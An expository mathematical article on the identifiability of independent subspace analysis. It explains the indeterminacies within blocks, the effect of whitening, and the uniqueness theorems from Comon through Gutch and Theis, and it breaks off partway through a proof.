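# Uniqueness of independent subspace analysis up to a change of basis within each subspace

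## Independent subspace analysis and what "unique up to" means

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is a statistical method for separating hidden signals that overlap in data. It looks for a linear change of coordinates that sorts the new coordinates into groups. Coordinates in different groups carry no information about one another, while coordinates in the same group may depend on each other in any way. Independent component analysis (ICA), the older and better-known method, is the special case in which every group has one coordinate. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, credits the extension to a 1998 paper by Jean-François Cardoso. The literature also calls ISA multidimensional independent component analysis.

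The standard illustration of ICA is a room with two speakers and two microphones, as in Hyvärinen and Oja's *Independent Component Analysis* (2000). Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, by Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, extends the example to several groups of people talking about unrelated topics, or more than one band playing. Two people in the same conversation react to each other, so their voices are not independent and the ICA assumption fails. ISA requires only that the groups be independent of each other.

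### The model

Let x be the vector of n numbers that an observer records, and s the vector of n hidden source coordinates behind them. The model is

x = As,

where A, the mixing matrix, is an invertible n × n matrix. The observer sees x and nothing else. Both A and s are unknown.

The source vector comes in M blocks, s = (s₁, …, s_M), and block m has dₘ coordinates. Independence between blocks means that the joint probability density is a product with one factor per block:

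p(s) = p₁(s₁) · p₂(s₂) · … · p_M(s_M).

The model puts no condition on the shape of a single factor. Splitting the columns of A in the same places gives A = [A₁ … A_M], so the observation is a sum of contributions, x = A₁s₁ + … + A_M s_M. The contribution of block m lies in the span of the columns of Aₘ, and this span is the subspace in the method's name. It is a subspace of the observation space, while the block sₘ is a list of dₘ numbers.

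Assuming a square A is less restrictive than it looks, because a problem with more sensors than source coordinates can be reduced to the square case. In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues do this with principal component analysis, which discards the directions in which the data do not vary.

Independent coordinates have zero covariance, but coordinates with zero covariance need not be independent. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the covariance matrix collects these numbers for all pairs. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair (y₁, y₂) that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4 each. The covariance is zero, but one coordinate is always zero, so the average of y₁²y₂² is 0, whereas it would be 1/4 if the coordinates were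 independent.

For these four points, a change of axes gives independent coordinates, because y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂ are two independent coin flips. The pair is therefore a mixture of two one-dimensional sources. If the probability is instead spread evenly over the unit circle, the covariance is still zero, but no choice of axes makes the coordinates independent. Knowing one coordinate always narrows the other to at most two values, and those values depend on the first. A two-dimensional source like this, which can't be split into independent one-dimensional sources, is called irreducible, and ISA is designed for sources of this kind.

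### Identifiability

The identifiability question, as Forré calls it, is how much the distribution of x determines about the mixing matrix A and the distribution of the sources s. It concerns distributions rather than samples, so the issue is what would remain undetermined even with unlimited data and a perfect algorithm. If two different pairs (A, s) and (A′, s′) both satisfy the model's assumptions and produce exactly the same distribution of x, no amount of data can distinguish them.

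Almost no model of this kind is identifiable outright, so theorems come with an "up to". *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) defines identifiability relative to a group of admissible symmetries, such as reorderings and rescalings of the coordinates, that we agree in advance to ignore. In calculus, for example, the antiderivative of a function on an interval is unique up to an additive constant. This means that adding a constant always gives another antiderivative, which takes one line to check, and that there are no others, which requires a theorem. "Identifiable up to" makes the same two claims about the admissible symmetries, and the strength of the result depends on the second claim, that there are no other solutions.

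Two outputs may differ in every entry and be equally correct. Theis points out in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* that an algorithm's output can't be compared with another solution without a list of the indeterminacies, which are the changes to a solution that leave the fit and all the assumptions intact.

### Changes that always fit

With one coordinate per block the indeterminacies are easy to see. Multiply a source by 5 and divide its column of A by 5, and x does not move. A factor of −1 works too, so even the sign is open. Since x is a sum of terms, the order of the terms is open as well. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) puts the ICA result in a form that carries over directly: A is identifiable up to multiplication on the right by a permutation matrix and a diagonal matrix. (Forré also lists a shift of the sources, which a constant offset in the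 data can absorb. Subtracting the mean from everything removes it, and the rest of this section takes all means to be zero.)

For larger blocks, replace the diagonal matrix by a block-diagonal one. Let L have invertible blocks L₁, …, L_M down its diagonal, with Lₘ of size dₘ × dₘ, and zeros elsewhere. Let P be a block permutation, a matrix that exchanges whole blocks of the same size and leaves the order inside each block alone. Now define

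A′ = ALP and s′ = P⁻¹L⁻¹s.

The data do not change, because the new factors cancel in the middle:

A′s′ = ALP P⁻¹L⁻¹s = As = x.

The new pair (A′, s′) also satisfies the assumptions. Since L⁻¹ is block-diagonal, block m of L⁻¹s is Lₘ⁻¹sₘ, which depends only on sₘ. Functions of independent vectors are independent, so the transformed blocks are independent of one another for any invertible matrices Lₘ. The density pₘ(t) of block m becomes |det Lₘ| · pₘ(Lₘt), and the joint density is still a product over blocks. The matrix P⁻¹ then only renumbers the blocks, which doesn't affect their independence. A′ is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices. So (A′, s′) is also a solution, which proves the easy half of the result.

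The columns of AₘLₘ differ from those of Aₘ, but they span the same subspace. Each new column is a combination of the old ones, and because Lₘ is invertible, each old column is a combination of the new ones. The block's contribution is also the same, since AₘLₘ · Lₘ⁻¹sₘ = Aₘsₘ. The coordinates that describe a point within the subspace change from sₘ to Lₘ⁻¹sₘ.

The restriction that P permutes only blocks of the same size is a notational convention. If a model lists a block of dimension 2 followed by one of dimension 1, swapping them changes the order of the dimensions but not the decomposition. Póczos and colleagues therefore allow permutations only among components of identical dimension.

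Composing two such changes gives another of the same type, and each has an inverse of the same type, so the changes form a group. Szabó and colleagues represent each change by a single block-permutation matrix, which has exactly one nonzero block in every row and column of blocks, and each nonzero block is invertible. Theis and others call the matrices Lₘ "scalings", after the one-dimensional case, but Theis explains in a footnote that a scaling in this sense may be a rotation or a shear.

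### What whitening removes

An arbitrary invertible matrix is a lot of freedom. A standard preprocessing step removes about half of it.

Let C be the covariance matrix of x. Whitening replaces x by C^(−1/2)x, where C^(−1/2) is the inverse of the symmetric square root of C. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so their covariance matrix is the identity I. Whitening requires finite variances, which the model by itself does not impose.

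The sources can have identity covariance as well, and the easy half is what permits it. Independence already makes the covariance between different blocks zero. Inside block m the covariance is some invertible matrix Σₘ, and the choice Lₘ = Σₘ^(1/2) turns sₘ into Σₘ^(−1/2)sₘ, which has covariance I. Nothing has been lost, because the model never fixed the scale or shape of sₘ to begin with. Writing x and A for the whitened data and their mixing matrix, one line finishes the argument:

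I = cov(x) = A cov(s) Aᵀ = AAᵀ.

A matrix with AAᵀ = I is orthogonal. It preserves lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The same calculation applies inside each block. Suppose two whitened solutions differ by the matrices Lₘ. The new block Lₘ⁻¹sₘ has covariance Lₘ⁻¹(Lₘ⁻¹)ᵀ, which must again be I, so Lₘ is orthogonal. Whitening therefore rules out stretching and shearing but still allows rotations and reflections, which preserve the identity covariance. Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, state that for blocks of any sizes, the ambiguity within each subspace is an invertible transformation before whitening and an orthogonal one after.

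Whitening is a convention that keeps, out of all the equally good descriptions, those with unit variances and no correlations. This choice is not evidence about a block's internal structure. If the block has two or more dimensions, infinitely many such descriptions remain.

An invertible d × d matrix L has d² free entries. The condition LᵀL = I equates two symmetric matrices, so it gives d(d+1)/2 separate equations, which leaves d² − d(d+1)/2 = d(d−1)/2 free parameters.

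| Dimension d of the block | Free parameters before whitening, d² | Free parameters after whitening, d(d−1)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 256 | 120 |

For d = 1, only the sign is left, a discrete choice that adds no continuous parameters. For d = 2 there is one angle, and for d = 3 there are three, as for the orientation of an aircraft. In general there is one angle for every pair of axes, so 16 axes give 120 angles. This freedom grows roughly with the square of the dimension, so large blocks keep a lot of it even after whitening.

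The count for a whole mixing matrix works the same way. There are n² unknowns before whitening and n(n−1)/2 after, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja write that whitening solves half of the ICA problem. In an ISA simulation, Szabó and Lőrincz took 50 two-dimensional sources, each spread uniformly over the shape of a letter of the English or Greek alphabet, and mixed all 100 coordinates with a random orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix has 4,950 parameters, and no data can determine 50 of them, one angle per letter.

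With 30,000 samples, their algorithm had an average error of 0.58 percent, on a scale where zero means that the estimated unmixing matrix times the true mixing matrix is exactly a block permutation. A stricter scale would penalize the algorithm for failing to recover information that the mixtures don't contain. The algorithm returned the letters in arbitrary order, each up to a rotation or reflection. A tilted A is as valid a two-dimensional source as an upright one, and a human reader can tell which way up it goes only by knowing the alphabet.

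### A circle and a coin in three dimensions

In one example, the mixing matrix has columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The first two source coordinates form one block, a point drawn uniformly from the unit circle. The third coordinate forms its own block and is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the first two. The data then lie on two horizontal circles of radius 1, centred at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1).

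Suppose the observer records x = (1.6, 1.8, 1). Only the third column has a nonzero third entry, so the coin's value is 1. Subtracting its contribution (1, 1, 1) leaves (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the circle block is (0.6, 0.8), which lies on the unit circle because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

Now give the circle's coordinates a quarter turn. The block reads (−0.8, 0.6), and the first two columns of the mixing matrix become (0, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) to compensate. The contribution of the circle to x is

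−0.8 · (0, −1, 0) + 0.6 · (1, 0, 0) = (0.6, 0.8, 0),

exactly as before. Somebody who followed "the first coordinate of the circle" would have seen it jump from 0.6 to −0.8 while nothing happened in the data. A different angle makes the same point look even more unlike itself: with the columns (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) the block reads (1, 0), as though one coordinate were fully active and the other silent.

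Before whitening, a shear is just as legitimate. With the columns (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the block has coordinates (−0.2, 0.8), since −0.2 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.8 · (1, 1, 0) still equals (0.6, 0.8, 0). In these coordinates the circle becomes a slanted ellipse whose two coordinates are correlated, so whitening excludes the shear. The unsheared circle only needs rescaling because, as Szabó and colleagues recall, any source with full rotational symmetry has a covariance matrix proportional to the identity. For the unit circle the factor is 1/2, so stretching the radius to √2 gives unit variances.

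Whitening also changes the angle between the blocks. In the raw data, the coin's line, along (1, 1, 1), makes an angle of about 35 degrees with the circle's plane. After whitening, the line is perpendicular to the plane, because the mixing matrix is orthogonal and so its columns are perpendicular. A whitened 3 × 3 mixing matrix has three free parameters. One is the arbitrary angle of rotation within the circle's plane. The other two give the direction of the coin's line, which also determines the plane perpendicular to it. These two are the only parameters ISA could recover here.

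Theis ran ordinary ICA, which looks for three separate axes, on data with this same layout, a two-dimensional irreducible source and a one-dimensional one. In 100 runs each, three standard algorithms (FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax) never reconstructed the original mixing matrix. JADE and Extended Infomax did recover the subspaces, up to their order. So the algorithms failed largely because the original matrix includes a particular pair of axes inside the two-dimensional block, and the mixtures don't determine that pair.

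### Is anything else free?

The changes described so far are always possible, but in some cases there are others. For example, if two one-dimensional blocks are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation that mixes the two blocks therefore produces two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian, so even the subspaces are not uniquely determined in this case.

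So the easy half could be a small part of the answer, and for years it was unclear how large a part it was for ISA in general. According to the abstract of *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, algorithms had been in use since the model first appeared, but a general uniqueness proof remained an open question. Two solutions for the same data are related by s′ = Bs, where B = A′⁻¹A. The blocks of s are independent of one another, and so are the blocks of s′. The question is whether B must then be block-diagonal up to a reordering of the blocks, or whether it can mix one block into another.

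## Uniqueness for single components and for blocks of equal size, 1994 to 2004

Pierre Comon settled the question of uniqueness for blocks of one coordinate in the early 1990s. Engineers already had working algorithms by then. Pavan and Miranda (2018) recount in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* that Ans, Hérault and Jutten showed in 1985 that mixed signals could be separated, but that people knew little at the time about why such methods worked or what their limits were.

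In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) described ICA as the search for a linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between the components of a vector. His theorem gives conditions under which this transformation is unique up to order and scale. Let the coordinates of s be mutually independent, with none constant and at most one Gaussian, and let B be invertible. If the coordinates of s′ = Bs are also independent, then B = ΛP, where Λ is a diagonal matrix and P is a permutation matrix.

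### Two Gaussians, and two of anything else

The condition on Gaussians looks odd until one tries to do without it. After whitening, B is orthogonal, so with two sources the only candidates are rotations and reflections. Take independent s₁ and s₂ with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them by an angle θ:

y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Two Gaussian sources have a joint density that depends only on the distance from the origin, so the density of the rotated pair is

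(1/2π) exp(−(y₁² + y₂²)/2) = (1/√2π) exp(−y₁²/2) · (1/√2π) exp(−y₂²/2).

The density factors at every angle, so no amount of data can favour one angle over another.

For most other distributions the rotation leaves a trace, and the squares of the coordinates are a convenient place to look for it. If y₁ and y₂ are independent, then y₁² and y₂² have zero covariance. Write κ for the excess kurtosis of a source, which for mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of s⁴ minus 3. A short calculation gives

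cov(y₁², y₂²) = ¼ (κ₁ + κ₂) sin² 2θ.

A Gaussian has κ = 0, so the covariance vanishes at every angle. A fair coin with values ±1 has κ = −2, and two coins rotated by 45 degrees have a covariance of −1. For two uniform sources, with κ = −1.2 each, it is −0.6. The trace disappears only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the rotation merely swaps the sources or flips their signs. (Two non-Gaussian sources can have values of κ that cancel. Their rotated versions are still dependent, but one has to look at other statistics to notice.)

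### The Darmois-Skitovich theorem

To prove that the Gaussian is the only exception, Comon relied on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. Let u₁, …, u_N be independent random variables, and let v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N and v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N be two weighted sums of them. If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every uᵢ for which aᵢ and bᵢ are both nonzero is Gaussian or constant.

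The proof runs through characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable u is the average of exp(itu), taken as a function of t. It determines the distribution completely, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of the separate characteristic functions. Let ψ be its logarithm, so that products become sums. Independence of the uᵢ gives one formula for the joint characteristic function of v₁ and v₂, independence of v₁ and v₂ gives another, and equating them yields

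ψ_v₁(t₁) + ψ_v₂(t₂) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(aᵢt₁ + bᵢt₂).

No term on the left depends on both t₁ and t₂. Differentiating once with respect to each therefore leaves

0 = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ ψᵢ″(aᵢt₁ + bᵢt₂).

For two sources, the equation becomes a₁b₁ψ₁″(p) = −a₂b₂ψ₂″(q), where p = a₁t₁ + b₁t₂ and q = a₂t₁ + b₂t₂. Unless the two sums are proportional, p and q can vary separately, so both sides must be constant. Then ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic, which means both sources are Gaussian.

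This version assumes finite variances, so that the derivatives exist. Pavan and Miranda outline the general proof, which does not need derivatives. For N sources, the first step is to show that each ψᵢ is a polynomial of degree at most N. By a theorem that goes back to Marcinkiewicz, the exponential of a polynomial is a characteristic function only for Gaussian and constant variables, so the degree of each ψᵢ is at most two.

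Comon's theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose the orthogonal matrix B is not a signed permutation. Then at least two of its columns have two or more nonzero entries. (If only one did, all the others would lie along coordinate axes, and the remaining column, being perpendicular to them, would have to lie along the last axis.) Take such a column, belonging to source sᵢ, with nonzero entries in rows j and k. The outputs s′ⱼ and s′ₖ are independent and both contain sᵢ, so sᵢ is Gaussian. The second column gives a second Gaussian source, but the theorem allows only one. A single Gaussian source causes no ambiguity because there is no other Gaussian source to mix it with.

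The argument compares only two outputs at a time. As Pavan and Miranda note, an algorithm therefore only needs to make its outputs pairwise independent, although the sources must be mutually independent. Theis later gave a simpler proof in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* that does not use the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. It starts from the fact that a vector has independent coordinates exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of its log density, or of its log characteristic function, is diagonal everywhere.

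Uniqueness depends more on independence than the emphasis on Gaussians suggests. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces independence with a weaker assumption, pairwise mean independence, under which knowing one source does not change the average of another. Under this assumption, having non-Gaussian sources no longer guarantees uniqueness.

The distinction between Gaussian and non-Gaussian sources is also less sharp in a finite sample than in the theorem. In *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014) recall that if all the sources are Gaussian, the data determine only the product AAᵀ. For whitened data this product is the identity, so the data can't reveal anything more about A. They then study sources that are Gaussian except for a small non-Gaussian share, which shrinks as the number of samples n grows. When the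 share shrinks faster than 1/√n, two mixing matrices with the same AAᵀ give different distributions at every n, but comparing distribution functions at the usual statistical precision can't tell them apart. For any fixed non-Gaussian source more data will eventually help, but it may take many samples if the source is close to Gaussian.

### Components without a basis

When Cardoso posed the multidimensional problem in 1998, he set it up geometrically. Instead of asking for a matrix and a list of source coordinates, one can ask for a way of writing the observation as a sum of vectors,

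x = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_M,

with each xₘ in its own subspace and the xₘ independent of one another. Together the subspaces fill the observation space without overlapping, so every x splits in exactly one way. Once the subspaces are fixed, so are the components, and nobody has had to choose a basis.

In the example of the circle and the coin, where (1.6, 1.8, 1) splits into (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the rule that extracts the circle's component from any observation is

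(x₁, x₂, x₃) → (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₃, 0),

where the subscripts now number the coordinates of x. In terms of the mixing matrix, this rule is the product of the circle's columns of A and the matching rows of A⁻¹. A change of basis inside the block cancels out of this product. Both subspaces enter the rule, however. Simply dropping a perpendicular onto the circle's plane would give (1.6, 1.8, 0), which still contains part of the coin. In raw data, then, one can't read off a component from its own subspace alone. Whitening removes this complication by making the subspaces perpendicular.

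The same view simplifies ordinary ICA, because the component, a column of the mixing matrix times the value of its source, is fixed even though the scale and sign of the source are arbitrary.

Cardoso tried the model on electrocardiogram recordings from a pregnant woman, with a two-dimensional component for the mother's heartbeat and a one-dimensional component for the fetus's. The geometric formulation makes it unnecessary to choose two particular waveforms for the mother's component, but it assumes that the plane they span is the correct one. Theis notes that Cardoso presented no result on whether independence determines the subspaces uniquely.

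### Blocks described by their length

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, took a more practical route. They modelled a block through its norm, meaning the length of the data's projection onto the subspace, and maximized the independence between the norms of different blocks. In such a model the density of a block has the form

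pₘ(sₘ) = q(‖sₘ‖),

so it depends on how long sₘ is and not on where it points. An orthogonal matrix Q preserves length, so pₘ(Qsₘ) = pₘ(sₘ). For whitened data, every orthonormal basis of the subspace then has exactly the same likelihood.

In the general ISA model, a rotation inside a block is harmless because the density rotates with the coordinates and the model allows the rotated density. In Hyvärinen and Hoyer's model, it is harmless because the density depends only on length, so rotation leaves it unchanged. They assumed this symmetry, so their fit isn't evidence that real blocks have it.

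Their model was practical to fit to images. Theis classes it as a special case of ISA with blocks of equal size, and points out that modelling the dependence explicitly avoids the hard problem of estimating a density in several dimensions. However, the method is no longer fully blind, because it assumes something about the shape of the sources.

On natural images, ordinary ICA learns filters that respond to stripes of a given orientation, width and position. These filters resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. With the subspace model, Hyvärinen and Hoyer obtained features closer to complex cells, which respond to stripes of a given orientation largely regardless of their exact position. For example, in an idealized block of two filters, one matches a pattern of stripes and the other matches the same pattern shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Stripes of strength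 r and phase φ then produce the responses r cos φ and r sin φ. A small shift of the image changes φ and therefore both responses, but their norm stays at r.

Rotating the basis of this block by an angle α either adds α to every phase or subtracts α from every phase. Choosing a "first filter" therefore only sets where the phase is zero, and that filter has no special meaning. The strength r does not depend on the choice.

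### Blocks of one fixed size

Theis (2004) proved in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis* that if every block has the same size k, the solution is unique up to the order of the blocks and an invertible transformation inside each one. The result assumes finite covariances and what Theis, two years later, called "some additional rather weak restrictions to the model".

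Theis used Ghurye and Olkin's 1962 extension of the Darmois-Skitovich theorem from numbers to vectors. Mahvari and Kramer (2024) state the extended theorem in *Stability of the Ghurye-Olkin Characterization of Vector Gaussian Distributions*. It concerns two sums of the same independent random vectors of dimension d, with square matrices in place of the weights aᵢ and bᵢ. If all these matrices are invertible and the two sums are independent, then every vector is Gaussian. If a vector enters only one of the sums, one can subtract it and apply the theorem to the remaining vectors.

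To see how this bears on ISA, cut the matrix B in s′ = Bs into k × k pieces Bᵢⱼ. With two blocks,

s′₁ = B₁₁s₁ + B₁₂s₂, s′₂ = B₂₁s₁ + B₂₂s₂.

The earlier derivation carries over almost word for word. The second derivative ψⱼ″ becomes a k × k matrix Hⱼ of second derivatives, and independence of s′₁ and s′₂ gives

B₁₁H₁(p)B₂₁ᵀ + B₁₂H₂(q)B₂₂ᵀ = 0.

Because B is invertible, the vectors p and q can again vary separately, so each of the two terms is constant. If B₁₁ and B₂₁ are both invertible, multiplying by their inverses shows that H₁ is constant, so ψ₁ is quadratic and s₁ is Gaussian.

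Equivalently, a non-Gaussian block can't enter two independent outputs through invertible matrices. If every piece of B is either invertible or zero, each non-Gaussian block must enter only one output. Each column of B then has one nonzero piece, and so does each row, since a row of zeros would make B singular. B is therefore a block permutation, and proving this is the hard half of the uniqueness result for this case.

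Real algorithms never produce exactly independent blocks, so it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately when the blocks are nearly independent. Mahvari and Kramer measure the dependence between the two sums by the largest gap ε between their joint characteristic function and the product of the separate ones. In the two-block case, with all four pieces invertible, the sources' characteristic functions then differ from Gaussian ones by at most a constant times ε. With more blocks, two sources may enter both sums in the same proportion (formally, with the same value of the second matrix times the inverse of the first). The bound proportional to ε then holds only for their combined contribution. For the individual sources, the error bound shrinks only like 1/√ln(1/ε), so reducing ε from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it by less than a third.

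### Singular cross terms

A matrix piece can also be singular without being zero. It then maps some directions of a block to zero but not others, and the Ghurye-Olkin theorem does not apply. This case doesn't arise for numbers, because every nonzero number is invertible.

This hole in the proof cannot be filled, because the result has a counterexample. Suppose a, b, c and d are four independent coin flips. The blocks (a, b) and (c, d) are independent, and so are the blocks (a, c) and (b, d). None of the variables is Gaussian and every block has size 2, yet the two solutions have different subspaces. The matrix B that connects them has four pieces, each with a single 1 and three zeros, so all four are singular. With these pieces, the equation above requires only that the off-diagonal entries of H₁ and H₂ vanish. This means that a is independent of b and c is independent of d, which is true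 of any four independent variables and does not restrict their individual distributions.

In a second example, each block is non-Gaussian but contains a Gaussian component. Let the blocks be (a, g) and (c, h), where a and c are coins, g and h are Gaussian with variance 1, and all four are independent. Rotating g and h into each other by any angle, while leaving the coins in place, gives two new independent blocks. Each cross term in B has one nonzero entry, so it is again singular, but this time there is a continuous family of solutions.

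The requirement that the pieces of B be invertible or zero excludes real failures of uniqueness as well as inconvenient cases. It would be mild if B were random, because a square matrix with random entries is invertible with probability one. But B connects two solutions that were both selected for having independent blocks, and in both examples that independence makes the pieces singular.

In both examples the blocks can be split further, (a, b) into two coins and (a, g) into a coin and a Gaussian. Requiring irreducible blocks, as Theis did in 2006, rules out both examples. But Ghurye and Olkin's theorem still does not apply to singular cross terms between irreducible blocks, so the proof needs another argument for those terms.

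### When no single size fits

Even where the fixed-size theorem applies, the user has to supply the block size k, and many datasets have no suitable value. The circle and the coin together have three dimensions. Setting k = 1 would require splitting the circle, which is impossible. Setting k = 2 fails because 3 is not divisible by 2, and k = 3 separates nothing because it puts everything into one block. Even when k divides the total dimension, a suitable split may not exist. For example, an irreducible block of size 3 and a single independent source have a total dimension of 4, but they can't be split into two independent pairs.

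If k is too large, there can be more than one solution instead of none. There are three ways to pair four independent one-dimensional sources and 945 ways to pair ten, and all of these pairings are equally valid for k = 2.

An algorithm given the wrong block size k still returns groups that are as independent as it can make them. Theis warns that such a decomposition is not unique. It depends on the algorithm and on the measure of dependence that the algorithm minimizes. The uniqueness theorem does not apply here, because it compares exact solutions and there are none. Two programs may therefore return different subspaces, not just different bases for the same subspaces, and nothing in the output would show that k was wrong.

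## Uniqueness for irreducible subspaces of unknown size, 2006 to 2012

Leaving the block sizes open avoids having to choose k, but requiring only that the blocks be independent is then too weak to guarantee uniqueness. For example, three independent sources can be grouped into independent blocks as {1, 2} and {3} or as {1} and {2, 3}, and no change of basis within the blocks turns one grouping into the other. Harold Gutch and Theis note in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) that putting all of x into a single block is also a trivial solution, since that block is independent of the empty remainder.

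### Irreducible blocks

Factoring whole numbers involves the same ambiguity, since 12 is both 3 · 4 and 2 · 6, and the factorization is unique only if all the factors have to be prime. In 2006, Theis proposed the corresponding condition for random vectors, called irreducibility. A vector y is an independent component of x if some invertible linear map turns x into a pair (y, z) in which y and z are independent. A vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension. An ISA of x is then an invertible linear map that turns x into mutually independent, irreducible blocks of any sizes. For the three sources, this leaves only the grouping {1}, {2}, {3}.

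Nearly a decade earlier, Lin had already defined irreducible factors for functions of several variables in *Factorizing Multivariate Function Classes*, treating two functions as the same if an invertible linear change of variables, a shift and a constant factor turn one into the other. Lin left uniqueness for later work.

Every random vector has an ISA in this sense. To find one, we can start with x as one block and keep splitting any block that can be split into independent parts. Each split produces smaller blocks, so the process ends after at most n − 1 steps. The result can be trivial, because a distribution with no special structure has no independent parts, and its ISA is a single block containing all of x.

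The word "mutually" in the definition is necessary for uniqueness. Let a and b be independent fair coins with values ±1, and let c = ab. Any two of the three variables are independent, but any two also determine the third. The vector (a, b, c) takes four values, which are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. It is irreducible, because a one-dimensional part would need at least two values and a two-dimensional part at least three, so independent parts would give at least six combinations. Theis's 2006 definition requires only pairwise independence, so the tetrahedron has two solutions, one block of three coordinates or three blocks of one, and uniqueness fails. Gutch and Theis wrote "mutually" a year later, which repairs the definition.

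### The uniqueness theorems

Theis's first theorem assumes that x has a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component. Any two ISAs of x then differ only in the order of blocks of the same dimension and in an invertible linear map inside each block. Both changes always turn one ISA of x into another.

Any two solutions have the same number of blocks and the same block sizes, even though the assumptions specify neither. For the circle and the coin, the data determine the sizes 2 and 1, just as they determine the subspaces.

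The condition on Gaussians rules out only a Gaussian variable that is independent of everything else. The theorem still allows an irreducible block whose coordinates are each Gaussian. For example, let g be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let e be an independent fair coin with values ±1, and consider the block (g, eg). Both coordinates are Gaussian, but the points lie on two crossing diagonals, and no linear map splits the block into independent parts.

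Such variables are common in practice, because people often model noise as Gaussian. Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues (2006) had introduced a method for this situation, non-Gaussian component analysis. It separates the data into two parts,

x = A_N s_N + A_G s_G,

where s_G is Gaussian and independent of s_N. The coordinates of s_N may depend on one another in any way. Theis and Kawanabe, in *Uniqueness of non-gaussian subspace analysis*, proved that the data determine both subspaces if the Gaussian part is as large as possible.

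Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011) showed in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* that the Gaussian and non-Gaussian subspaces are unique exactly when the non-Gaussian part has the smallest possible dimension, and the Gaussian part therefore the largest. The only exception is the trivial case in which the non-Gaussian part fills the whole space. With a coin and two Gaussians as the independent sources, for example, a one-dimensional non-Gaussian part must be the coin's line, but a two-dimensional one can combine that line with any of the infinitely many directions in the Gaussian plane.

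Theis's second theorem combines the two results by separating the Gaussian part from the rest, then applying the first theorem to the rest. The only remaining assumption is finite covariance, and the solution is unique up to the order of the blocks, an invertible map inside each non-Gaussian block, and an invertible map inside the Gaussian part as a whole.

The blocks (a, g) and (c, h) from the previous section, each made of a coin flip and a Gaussian, had a continuous family of solutions. Under the new definition, they split into a line for a, a line for c and one plane for g and h. All three subspaces are unique, because rotating g and h into each other now changes only the basis of the plane.

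### Matching the blocks of two solutions

Theis published only a sketch of the proof in 2006. Let s consist of independent irreducible blocks s₁, …, s_M, and let y be any irreducible independent component of s. To prove the theorem, it is enough to show that y must be one of these blocks up to a change of basis, because the blocks of two solutions can then be matched one at a time.

The sketch then narrows the question by dimension. It reduces the general case to one in which no block of s is larger than y, and that case to one with just two pieces: a block s₁ of the same dimension as y and a smaller remainder s₂. There

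y = A₁s₁ + A₂s₂,

and it remains to show that A₁ is invertible and A₂ is zero, so that y is s₁ in another basis. Theis derives the claim about A₁ from linear algebra. The claim about A₂ is harder and uses the factorization of the characteristic function.

As printed, the claim about A₁ is too broad, because it assumes only that y is irreducible. Let s₁ be uniform on a sphere in three dimensions and s₂ uniform on a circle. Let y have three coordinates: the sum of the first coordinates of s₁ and s₂, the second coordinate of s₁, and the second coordinate of s₂. The sum depends on both of the other coordinates, and a calculation with fourth moments confirms that y is irreducible. But the last row of A₁ is zero, so A₁ is not invertible. This example doesn't affect the theorem, which uses the claim only when y is an independent component of s, unlike the y here.

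The 2007 proof by Gutch and Theis avoids the problem. Their main lemma concerns any division of s into two independent parts y₁ and y₂, irreducible or not: each irreducible block of s goes entirely into one part or the other. (For whole numbers, the corresponding fact is that a prime which divides a product divides one of its factors.)

The theorem follows from the lemma. Let y₁ be the smallest block in either solution, and let y₂ contain the other blocks of the same solution. By the lemma, y₁ is made up of whole blocks from the other solution. None of them is smaller than y₁, so there can be only one, and it has the same dimension. Removing this matched pair and repeating the argument pairs up all the blocks, so both solutions have the same number of blocks and the same block sizes.

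### Why an irreducible block cannot be divided

To prove the lemma, whiten everything, so that y = Bs with an orthogonal matrix B. Let B₁ₖ be the piece of B that carries block sₖ into y₁, and B₂ₖ the piece that carries it into y₂. The lemma holds if one of these two pieces is always zero. Suppose instead that both are nonzero for some k. Because B is orthogonal, s = Bᵀy, and therefore

sₖ = B₁ₖᵀy₁ + B₂ₖᵀy₂.

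The first term always lies in U, the subspace of the block's coordinate space spanned by the columns of B₁ₖᵀ. The second lies in V, the subspace spanned by the columns of B₂ₖᵀ. Together U and V span the block's coordinate space, since otherwise B would not be invertible. The next step depends on whether U and V share a nonzero vector.

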